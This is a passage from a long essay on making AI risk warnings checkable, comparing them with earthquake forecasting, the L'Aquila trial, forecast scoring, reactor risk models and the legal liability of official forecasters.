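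### When the warning prevents the event

A warning that leads an AI company to prevent a disaster looks the same afterwards as a false alarm. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards as a precaution, and the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the model needed them.

People argued over the same question after the "millennium bug". Programmers warned in the 1990s that older computers would misread the year 2000. By common estimates, companies and governments spent at least $300 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics pointed out that some countries had spent far less and had hardly any more trouble. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers, or used software that others had already repaired. The comparison suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that all of it was.

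AI models sometimes allow a clearer comparison, because a company can withhold a model and release it later. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions, and the mass misuse it had feared from GPT-2 never happened. This was about as close to an identifiable false alarm as AI has produced. It did little direct harm, since researchers lost only nine months' access to a model that soon became obsolete, but sceptics cited it for years.

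Open-weight models give outsiders another way to check warnings. If an assessor warns that a closed model could help attackers shut down power stations, and an open-weight model with the same ability later circulates without safeguards, outsiders can see whether such attacks follow. A year without attacks would be weak evidence against a warning of a 1 per cent annual risk, since there would probably be none that year even if the warning were correct. But it would be strong evidence against a claim that attacks were likely within months.

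An assessor can make its warnings easier to check by separating what a model can do from what might happen as a result. For example, testers can investigate the claim "Without safeguards, this model can plan an attack that novices could carry out" in a secure laboratory, even if the company never releases the model. If novices still fail, the warning was wrong about the model's ability, whatever happened in the outside world. If they succeed, the danger was real, although nobody can know whether an attacker would have used the model.

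The assessor should not decide alone which of its warnings were justified, because it could claim every quiet month as a success, while its critics could call the same month a false alarm. Independent testers could review each warning after a fixed period and record whether the AI had the ability described in the warning, whether anyone changed their plans because of the warning, and whether the harm occurred where nobody had taken precautions. Many cases would remain undecided, and the published record should count them separately from hits and false alarms.

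## Can a warning be credible when the event has never happened?

Independent reviews of old warnings can build an assessor's reputation, but only if the events it warns about sometimes occur. Seismologists have long faced a version of this problem, because the worst earthquakes may strike a region centuries apart. For decades many hoped to solve it by predicting earthquakes outright, but official agencies stopped promising predictions after long and public disappointments in California and Japan. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international commission, defines a prediction as a statement that an earthquake of a given size will or will not strike a given area within a given time, whereas a forecast gives only a probability.

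### Parkfield and Tokai

Parkfield, a hamlet on California's San Andreas fault, had earthquakes in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The US Geological Survey says that seismograms from 1901 and 1922 looked remarkably alike, which suggested that the same piece of fault broke about every 22 years. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast with 95 per cent confidence that the next earthquake would come before 1993, most probably around 1988. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the national evaluation council had approved. Scientists filled the area with instruments and arranged to alert the authorities if the fault seemed about to break. In October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 tremor, officials announced a better than one-in-three chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours, but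 it did not come.

The Parkfield earthquake came in September 2004. According to CISN, California's seismic network, it ruptured the fault from south-east to north-west, the opposite direction to the previous three. In 1934 and 1966, a magnitude 5 foreshock had come 17 minutes before the earthquake, but in 2004 there was no foreshock. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) found no obvious precursors, even though few faults in the world had so many instruments. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

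LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* treats the missed forecast as the 5 per cent outcome. The dates of the earlier earthquakes suggest that 95 per cent confidence was too high from the start, although one failure can't refute such a forecast. The intervals between those earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. They average 22 years, but the last two differ by 20. Bakun and Lindh got their narrow window by treating the 1934 earthquake as about ten years early. Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that such models rest largely on selected data, and that later versions, which have more adjustable parameters, are harder to prove wrong.

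In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake could strike the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo, at any time. In 1978 Japan passed a law that set up a system to predict the earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency watched for slow slipping on the fault, which some scientists expected to speed up in the days before the fault broke. If a small panel of seismologists judged the signs to be real, the prime minister could declare a state of warning that would stop trains and close schools and banks across the region.

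No Japanese prime minister ever declared a Tokai earthquake warning. The Tokai earthquake still hasn't come, but others killed more than 6,000 people around Kobe in 1995 and nearly 20,000 in the north-east in 2011, and nobody had officially predicted either. Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, had argued for years that the warning system relied on a precursor nobody had shown to exist, and that it drew attention away from other regions. In 2017 a government panel accepted that scientists could not predict earthquakes reliably enough to justify the shutdown a warning would trigger. The law behind the system remains in force, but the Japan Meteorological Agency now issues much more modest statements.

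### A hundredfold rise to less than 1 per cent

That statement is a form of operational earthquake forecasting, which relies on earthquakes' tendency to cluster. Any earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more, and the rate of triggered earthquakes falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the first. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so a region has roughly 10,000 of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. Most triggered earthquakes are therefore small, but occasionally one is larger than the one that triggered it. People then call the earlier earthquake a foreshock, but nobody can identify it as one before the larger earthquake happens.

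A forecaster can use these regularities to update the odds every day. Jordan (2010), in *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, estimates that recent seismic activity can sometimes raise the probability to between 100 and 1,000 times its long-term level. Suppose that a damaging earthquake strikes a certain town once every 500 years on average. In an ordinary week the chance is about

1 ÷ (500 × 52) = 1 in 26,000, or 0.004 per cent

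If a swarm of small earthquakes raises the probability of a large one a hundredfold, it becomes 1 in 260 (just under 0.4 per cent). Under the cost-loss rule, a family that can easily sleep away from a weak chimney should do so, but emptying the town for a week is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1/260 of the loss it would prevent. If a mayor ordered an evacuation every time the probability reached this level, no large earthquake would follow in 259 cases out of 260, but a mayor who waited for a 50 per cent chance would never order one. Jordan and colleagues conclude that turning such low probabilities into yes-or-no alarms always throws information away.

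The commission that the Italian government appointed after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake acknowledged the limits of short-term forecasting. The probability of a large earthquake usually stays below 1 per cent a day, and nobody had convincingly shown that publishing such forecasts protects people better than building codes and long-term hazard maps do. But an amateur's predictions had alarmed the public that year, and the commission's members had seen how such predictions spread when officials publish nothing. They recommended regular public forecasts, with thresholds for action agreed in advance and continuous testing against later earthquakes.

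Earthquake forecasts can be tested because small earthquakes are common. The day after the L'Aquila earthquake, Italian seismologists began making experimental 24-hour forecasts of aftershocks, and later checks showed that these had tracked the sequence well. The seismologist Leila Mizrahi reports that a group of experts recommends that forecasters share their code and archive their forecasts so that others can check them. She also notes that current models never give a high probability for a large earthquake. Their forecasts of large earthquakes are credible partly because they can be tested on small ones, and seismologists have confirmed a relation between the two all over the world. Nobody has found a comparable relation between small AI incidents and catastrophes.

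### Japan's earthquake advisories

On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off south-western Japan injured at least 16 people and caused tsunamis of up to 50 centimetres (Ogasa, 2024, *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*). It struck at the edge of the Nankai Trough, where great earthquakes sometimes come in pairs. The two were about 32 hours apart in 1854 and about two years apart in the 1940s, according to a leaflet from the Cabinet Office of Japan. Under a scheme that began in 2019, an earthquake of magnitude 7 or an abnormal slow slip on the fault can lead to an alert (Fukushima, 2024, *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024 against Nankai megathrust earthquakes*). The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first Nankai advisory on the evening of the earthquake.

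Officials said that of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more around the world since 1904, six were followed within a week by one of roughly magnitude 8 or above. That is a chance of about 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in an ordinary week on the Nankai Trough. *Japan's 'megaquake' warning explained* (2024) quotes two scientists outside the government, Bradley and Hubbard, who reached a similar figure from a Californian rule of thumb that any earthquake has about a 5 per cent chance of being a foreshock. Only about one in eight of the larger earthquakes that follow should be 0.9 of a magnitude bigger, so the chance of a magnitude 8 is roughly 0.6 per cent.

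Japan ties different advice to different odds.

| Situation | Chance of a great earthquake within a week | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week, Nankai Trough | About 1 in 1,000 | Usual preparations |
| After a magnitude 7 at the Nankai Trough | 1 in several hundred | Check supplies and escape routes, and carry on with daily life |
| After a magnitude 7 off northern Japan | About 1 in 100 | The same, and be ready to leave at once |
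| After a magnitude 8 on part of the Nankai Trough | About 1 in 15 | People who could not escape a tsunami in time leave for a week |

The Japan Times (2024) lists securing furniture and agreeing how to contact relatives among the measures for the August advisory. These take little effort, but some people did much more. The prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia, and officials told 707 municipalities to review their evacuation plans, according to Newsday. Bullet trains slowed down on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka. The resort of Shirahama closed its beaches in the busiest week of the summer, and hotels along the coast lost bookings. A 0.4 per cent probability can hardly justify closing a beach if bathers can reach high ground in minutes, though it might if they can't.

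Most households did less than the government hoped. Ohtani and Hayashi's internet survey, *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, found that the advisory had little effect on preparedness and that a quarter of people took no action. The advisory lapsed after a week without a great earthquake. When another strong earthquake struck nearby in January 2025, the agency's panel met that night, found that it was below the magnitude 7 threshold and issued no advisory. Because the threshold was public, the panel could explain this decision as easily as its earlier decision to issue an advisory.

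A separate scheme covers northern Japan. The government created it because a magnitude 7 earthquake had struck there two days before the March 2011 disaster. The first advisory under the scheme came on 9 December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, and another followed on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7. After the second, Rikuzentakata, a city devastated by the 2011 tsunami, sent a survey to 1,000 adults. The local newspaper Tohkai Shimpo published the results in *認知度は58％まで向上* (菅野, 2026). Of those who replied, about 58 per cent had known of the advisory by name before it was issued, up from 39 per cent for the first one. About 34 per cent checked their emergency supplies, 31 per cent did nothing, and 90 per cent thought Japan should keep issuing such advisories. Only 47 per cent of the adults surveyed replied, and they were probably the more interested residents.

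Yoshio Nakamura, who runs the city's disaster office, expects people to get used to advisories that aren't followed by an earthquake. He is watching whether they make a habit of checking their supplies or of ignoring the advice. If each advisory has a 1 in 100 chance of being followed by the earthquake it warns of, a resident could easily live through dozens without seeing one.

### How forecasters earn a record

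Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, since anyone can achieve it by quoting the long-run average every day. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling one day from another. It is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

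where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance every day. Another gives 60 per cent on five days, which include all three wet ones, and zero on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores differ:

(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

(3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) ÷ 10 = 0.12

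Ten days of results were enough to suggest that the second forecaster is more useful to anyone planning a picnic. A weather service collects thousands of such results a year.

When events are very rare, a less accurate forecaster can get the better score. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, there is a 90 per cent chance that the next ten years will pass without one. A forecaster who said "zero" every year would then have a perfect score, slightly better than a colleague who gave the correct probability. Ruling out an annual risk of 1 per cent by the usual statistical standard would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, because the chance of seeing none takes that long to fall to 5 per cent.

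Japan's agency had too few Nankai earthquakes to work from, so it counted earthquakes worldwide. Even that gave it only six cases, so the true frequency could reasonably be anywhere between about 1 in 650 and 1 in 110, and "one in several hundred" was as precise as the evidence allowed. AI assessors have no cases elsewhere to count. The sceptics are right that no track record supports a probability of AI doom, and more forecasting practice won't directly answer their complaint.

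### What an AI assessor can be scored on

An assessor can still make forecasts about events that happen every few months. It could forecast how well the best model will do on a named test by a certain date, how many incidents of a defined kind developers will report in the next quarter, or how long skilled testers will need to defeat a new model's safeguards. AISI has measured the last of these. Its testers broke one model's protections against biological misuse in about ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later.

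AISI's figures on cyber skills show that it is far from having a forecasting record. It tests models on hacking tasks and estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would take, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of how long this length takes to double from 8 months to 4.7. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did far better than either trend implied.

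The institute had checked that the February estimate would stay between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model were left out. That range measures how steadily the curve fits past models. It is not a margin of error for new ones, and the next two fell well off the curve. AISI had fairly called the curve neither a prediction nor a law, but that also means nobody can score its accuracy. To build a track record, the institute would have to publish a range for the next models before testing them, then report how often the results fell inside it.

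Its July 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months came closer to passing such a test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautioned that the result could not show whether open models would match the big jumps of that spring. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model whose weights came out in November performed about as well on three new tests as a closed model from June, which puts the gap at five months, within the estimated range.

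Tests also become less informative as models learn to pass them. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models were already succeeding on nearly all the long tasks. In early December two OpenAI models completed the institute's hardest cyber test, a simulated attack on a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A forecaster could have predicted that result correctly without knowing how much harder a test the models could pass. Results from a replacement test also can't be compared with earlier ones unless the institute runs the old and new tests side by side for a while.

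Incident counts may rise because companies have started to report more, so a forecaster would have to set the definition of an incident and the reporting rules before making a forecast. As with warnings, someone other than AISI should judge whether its forecasts came true.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to estimate how well AI would do a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected a score of about 13 per cent, and the actual score was 50 per cent. In the 2022 tournament where worried experts and professional forecasters disagreed widely about extinction, the organisers also asked about the International Mathematical Olympiad. The professionals gave AI a 2 per cent chance of gold-medal performance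 by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 9 per cent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found no clear relation between how accurate people had been on the questions it could already score and how likely they thought extinction was. The experts' greater accuracy is therefore little reason to trust their much higher estimates of catastrophic risk. An AI assessor with an excellent record on capabilities would have shown that it understands the technology, but its estimate of the chance of catastrophe would also depend on attackers, defenders and governments, about which the record contains almost nothing.

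Forecasts have often predicted AI's effects too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, because he expected AI to read scans better than they could within five years. A decade later many countries are short of radiologists. A warning of harm has to be right about both AI's abilities and their use, and forecasts so far have tended to underestimate the first and overestimate the second.

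Surveys of AI researchers are even less steady. Their median estimate for when machines would do every task better than people moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. The 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, also asked some of them a question that sounds nearly the same, when AI could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. Between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, a view about policy that can't be checked against later events.

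### Modelling a disaster nobody has seen

Engineers can also estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that have happened or can be tested, then combining the probabilities. The model for this method is the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for some 14,500 reactor-years and five cores had melted, a rate of about 1 in 3,000. Some of those reactors were very different from the ones in the study, but its estimate was probably too low. The study was better at identifying likely causes. It stressed small leaks and human error over the giant pipe break that had worried regulators, and in 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators destroyed a core at Three Mile Island.

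Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on AI risk modelling that tried to apply this approach but left much of it unresolved. A model that covers only some of the ways an AI disaster might happen gives a lower bound on the risk. That bound is useful for comparing precautions, but it is dangerous to treat it as an assurance that a system is safe.

Combining the steps is also treacherous. Most current models treat them as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. If an attack has four steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, independence gives

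0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6 per cent

If the same underlying skill decides all four, the chance could be as high as 50 per cent. Modelling the links between steps properly soon becomes unmanageable, because ten steps have 45 pairwise links and there is hardly any data on most of them.

Experts have to estimate many of the missing numbers, and few people understand both AI and, say, the practical difficulties of growing a virus. Some researchers have asked language models for estimates instead. The models' estimates often resemble the experts', but the experts may be wrong, and a government that used the models would be relying on AI to judge how dangerous AI is.

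The participants found no way to validate a whole model unless the catastrophe it describes happens, but they suggested testing its parts. A trial can measure how much an AI helps novices with one step of an attack, and modellers can compare the result with the figure they had assumed. They can also build several models on different assumptions. If all of these rank screening DNA orders above some other precaution, a minister can act on the ranking even if the models' estimates of the damage differ tenfold. The reactor study's history supports this advice.

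### Stating a doubtful probability

An assessor that has done all this will still be very unsure, and must say so in a form people can use. Words alone are risky because people can mean very different odds by the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

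British intelligence assessments now use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent and "remote chance" means 5 per cent or less. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre, projects AI-enabled threats to 2028, and a fixed scale would let readers check such projections afterwards. The scale is too coarse for catastrophes, because "remote chance" covers both 1 in 25 and 1 in a million. A scale for catastrophic AI risk would need several steps below 5 per cent, each perhaps a tenth as likely as the one above, with the numbers always printed beside the words.

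Ranges avoid some false precision if the assessor explains where they come from. In the 2022 tournament, the median professional forecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and the median expert put it at 3 per cent. Averaging these figures would give an estimate that neither group held. A report that gives the range as "between 0.4 and 3 per cent" should say that it describes a disagreement between two groups, because readers could otherwise take it for one group's margin of error.

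Japan's earthquake committee handled a similar problem openly in September 2025. It had put the chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years at about 80 per cent, but replaced that figure with two. A method that uses measurements of how the land rose in past earthquakes gave "60 to 90 per cent or more", and one that uses only their dates gave 20 to 50 per cent. The committee could not say which method was better, but advised using the higher figure for preparation. Some people must have found this confusing, although a mayor could see that even the lower figure justified stronger sea walls.

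Scenarios suit questions that nobody can answer with a number. Japanese planners use a worst case in which a Nankai earthquake and tsunami kill hundreds of thousands of people and cause about a trillion dollars of damage, according to China Daily's *What is Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake advisory?* (2024). Hospitals can use it to estimate how many beds they might need, but readers easily mistake it for a forecast. Events worse than the "worst case" are also possible. Temblor's *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?* shows that officials raised their estimate of the largest earthquake expected there from magnitude 8.6 in 2003 to 9.1 by 2012, after the disaster in the north-east had surprised them.

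Publishing dissent lets readers see disagreements that an agreed range hides. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's analysts correctly disagreed, and the estimate printed their reasons. Few members of Congress read the full document before voting for war, so the dissent did little good at the time, but it left a record of who had judged the evidence better. An AI assessor that published dissents under the names of the teams responsible could build up such a record on smaller questions and use it to decide which teams to trust on larger ones.

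AISI's directors could have made their November letter easier to check by adding what they expected to see within six months if they were right, such as doubling times that stayed below five months. If those signs did not appear, the directors would have to lower their estimate or explain publicly why they hadn't. The missing signs would not prove that the danger was imaginary, just as a quiet week does not prove a seismologist wrong.

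## Who is liable when a warning is wrong, late or missing?

Most forecasters who get a warning wrong lose only some public trust. But in October 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison over what they had told people, or let people believe, before an earthquake. Higher courts later cleared the scientists. American law protects official forecasters from nearly all claims for damages. An AI assessor could face claims from people it failed to warn and from companies that lost business because of a warning. Its tests could also do harm, as AISI found in July 2026.

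### The L'Aquila trial

Small earthquakes began near L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy, in October 2008. More than 100 struck in March 2009 alone. Walls cracked, schools closed as a precaution, and an amateur named Giampaolo Giuliani alarmed people by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, but one of magnitude 4.1 struck that afternoon.

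*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) uses court records to reconstruct what happened next. Police recorded a phone call from Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, to Daniela Stati, a regional politician. He was furious about the announcement, because nobody can promise that there will be no more earthquakes. But he also said he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila as "more of a media move", to calm people down. He said they would explain that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because the tremors released energy and so prevented a big earthquake. Most seismologists reject this idea. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much energy as a magnitude 4, so a hundred magnitude 4 tremors would release less than 4 per cent of the energy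 of a magnitude 6.3.

The scientists met for an hour on the evening of 31 March as members or guests of the Major Risks Commission. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Franco Barberi, the acting chairman, added that a big earthquake would strike L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings and plan better. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

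Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had already done so earlier that day. He told a local television station that there was no danger, that scientists thought the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. Broadcasters used this interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting.

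At 3.32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people. Weaker tremors had come late the evening before. Some families had always spent the night outdoors after a tremor, but this time they stayed in bed, and their surviving relatives blamed the reassurance.

The prosecution's case against the L'Aquila scientists, as Nature (2011) described it before the trial, was that their commission had analysed the risk poorly and given frightened people "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information". Many scientists abroad believed their colleagues were being prosecuted for failing to predict the earthquake, a misunderstanding that Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* corrects using the judge's written reasons. The judge, Marco Billi, accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but he agreed with the prosecution's case. He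 reasoned that if scientists cannot predict an earthquake, they cannot predict the absence of one either, so they had no grounds for reassuring anybody. They had also failed to consider how weak the city's buildings were and how many people lived in them. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, Billi considered them more guilty because they had taken part uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation", and he gave them two years more than the prosecutor had requested.

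To convict anyone of manslaughter, Billi also had to link the reassurance to particular deaths. He asked how each victim had behaved in earlier tremors, whether they had heard about the meeting, and whether they had changed their habits afterwards. He left out some of the dead, including an elderly woman who always slept near her front door during tremors but whose roof fell too quickly for this to save her. He held the seven responsible for 29 deaths.

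An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014. It disagreed with Billi about what their job had been.

| | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What the meeting was | A formal session of the commission, with a public purpose | Advice to the department, with too few members present for a formal session |
| What the scientists had to assess | The tremors, the buildings and the people exposed | The tremors; no regulation required more |
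| Quality of their analysis | Too approximate and generic | Scientifically correct |
| Who was responsible for what the public heard | All seven defendants | The department and De Bernardinis |

The judges upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the deaths and reduced his sentence to two years. In November 2015 the supreme court confirmed both decisions. It found that Italian law required the commission to be careful but prescribed no method for assessing risk, so the judges could not blame individual scientists for the one they used. A separate court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

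The scientists' lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a link between the meeting and the victims' behaviour, and that their clients were not responsible for an interview that somebody else gave. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues add in *The l'Aquila trial* that the reassuring message did not come from the experts' meeting. These seismologists may have been partial, since they worked at INGV, as two of the defendants had. But De Bernardinis spoke to the television station before the scientists met, which supports their claim.

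Imperiale and Vanclay are more critical and call the meeting a political stunt. They found that two of the scientists telephoned Bertolaso that evening to say it had gone "as instructed". According to Motherboard, the energy theory came up during the discussion and none of the experts objected. The acquittals look right as criminal law, because an incomplete discussion falls far short of manslaughter. Its members still gave poor advice by letting a politician leave believing they had given her grounds to reassure people. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey welcomed the ruling but told Physics World that seismologists must "take responsibility for how the information is communicated".

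### What Italy changed

The government amended the civil protection law by decree in May 2012, during the trial. The old text defined forecasting as identifying the causes of disasters and the risks that followed from them, without allowing for disasters that nobody can forecast. Under the new text, forecasting means identifying "probable risk scenarios" and, where possible, issuing alerts. Scotti thinks this wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction if it had been in force in 2009.

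A much broader change came in 2026. The government's reasons for it, in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (2026), include a protest by mayors in the hills of Friuli, in the north-east. In April 2025 their assembly voted to suspend all civil protection work except training and school visits until parliament protected them from prosecution for honest mistakes. The version of the bill that the Senate passed in August, published in the Camera dei Deputati's *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (2026), exempts people from punishment for negligence if they followed official guidelines or good practice that suited the particular case. Volunteers, and officials taking urgent measures in an emergency, are liable only for gross negligence. Judges must also consider how uncertain the science was, what data and staff were available, and what part each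 person played.

President Sergio Mattarella signed the law in November but wrote to parliament and the prime minister with objections. He thought the exemptions for politicians and volunteers were too broad, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Scudo penale alla Protezione civile*. Sky TG24's *Legge su protezione civile, Mattarella firma ma muove rilievi* (2026) reported that he also asked whether parliament should be writing separate criminal liability rules for one sector after another.

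The new rules probably would not have protected De Bernardinis. He gave his interview before there was an emergency to manage, so the gross negligence test would probably not have applied, and no sensible guideline would tell an official to say there is no danger. The Senate's text also doesn't mention the Major Risks Commission, whose members include university professors, who may not count as civil protection staff. The people at the centre of the L'Aquila case could therefore be among those with the least certain protection.

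### The fishermen and the weather buoy

On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the Sea Fever and the Fairwind, left Cape Cod in Massachusetts for Georges Bank, a fishing ground far out in the Atlantic. The National Weather Service had forecast good weather. By the time it issued a gale warning early the next morning, the boats were already in the gale and could not turn back. Winds rose above 70 knots and waves above 30 feet. The Fairwind capsized and three of its crew died, and a wave swept a fourth man off the Sea Fever.

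A government buoy on Georges Bank was supposed to measure the wind, but a ship had apparently damaged it in August. From September its wind readings were unreliable, so forecasters stopped receiving them. The government planned to replace the buoy, but two possible replacements drifted away. Nobody told the fishermen that the readings were missing. The families sued, and in *Brown v. United States* (Tauro, 1984) a federal judge held the government liable for failing to maintain the buoy.

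The appeal court reversed that decision in 1986 because of the discretionary function exception, the US rule that bars most damages claims over officials' policy judgements. The exception applies even if officials abuse their discretion. Courts ask whether the official had a choice, and whether it was the kind of choice that involves social, economic or political policy. In *Brown v. United States* (Aldrich, 1986), the court decided that how much to spend on buoys, computers and forecasters was that kind of choice.

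The families relied on a 1955 case in which the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark and a tug ran aground. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to build a lighthouse, but had to keep the light working once sailors depended on it. Bailey Aldrich, who wrote the 1986 opinion, thought the forecast was different because an unlit lighthouse on the official list misleads sailors about where the rocks are, whereas the Weather Service never claimed that its forecast included wind readings from Georges Bank. He added that if reliance on a public service were enough to make the government liable, the exception would protect it only against people who did not use the service.

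Aldrich also worried that if the government lost, a Coast Guard officer who could afford only one of three needed buoys might place none, because a partial effort would bring a lawsuit and no effort would not. This is a good argument against judging a forecast by what a richer agency could have produced, but a weaker one for keeping quiet about the missing data. Telling fishermen about the buoy would have cost the government almost nothing, and they could have treated the forecast with more suspicion, but the court thought the Weather Service was entitled to withhold such details.

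Later courts have applied the same rule to other warnings. The US Department of Justice's *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* notes that the rule was used to reject a claim over the lack of an alert about dangerous currents off a beach. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, named "the dangers of over warning" among the policy concerns that forecasters must weigh.

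The exception does not protect officials who break a specific rule that leaves them no choice. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a family to sue after a baby caught polio from a vaccine, because the family alleged that regulators had licensed it without first receiving the safety data the law required. The exception also does not protect ordinary carelessness, such as a forecaster driving a government car into a cyclist. It applies only to claims for damages, so it would not by itself stop a criminal prosecution like the one in L'Aquila.

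### GNS Science and its helicopter pilots

After the eruption at Whakaari in December 2019, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, charged 13 companies, public bodies and individuals. One was GNS Science, the geological service that had set the volcano's alert level. A court dismissed the main charge against GNS before the trial. The remaining charge concerned the helicopter pilots who flew GNS staff to the island between April 2016 and December 2019, rather than its warnings. GNS Science's *Whakaari Update* says this charge had nothing to do with the day of the eruption, and RNZ's *GNS Science pushes for lower fine over Whakaari failings* (2024) reports that WorkSafe's lawyer told the court the same.

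Before each visit to the volcano, GNS assessed the danger to its scientists and, where necessary, marked areas they must not enter. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* (Thomas, 2024), the judge found that these assessments went far beyond what GNS published in its alerts. The pilots had to wait on the volcano while the scientists worked, but GNS had no formal way of showing them the assessments. Scientists and pilots talked before or during trips, but GNS kept no record of these talks and admitted that on some days the pilots probably didn't hear everything.

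GNS pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of failing to consult and coordinate with the helicopter companies. Judge Thomas started from a fine of NZ$90,000 and cut it by 40 per cent, to NZ$54,000, for the plea, a clean safety record and help with the investigation. GNS pointed out that the money would come from its operating budget and so reduce its service to the public. The judge thought it more important to hold public bodies to account.

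The case concerned an agency that knew more about a danger than it formally told the people working alongside it, so it set no precedent for punishing a wrong alert level. Nobody working for GNS was hurt, but workplace safety law punishes employers for exposing people to a risk, even if no accident follows.

### Does fear of liability change warnings?

People who worry about liability predict three different effects: too many warnings, silence and vagueness. Each could happen under different rules. Suppose that a missed event costs the forecaster a personal penalty M, in legal trouble or lost reputation, and a false alarm costs F. If p is the probability of the event, a forecaster who thinks only of these penalties will warn when

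p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the penalties for a missed event and a false alarm are equal, the forecaster warns when the probability is above 50 per cent. If the penalty for a missed event is 99 times larger, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The cost-loss rule would justify a threshold that low only if protection were very cheap. When courts punish only missed events, liability pushes forecasters to issue more warnings. If courts also punish false alarms, forecasters are safest writing that an event "cannot be ruled out", which is never wrong but gives people no useful information.

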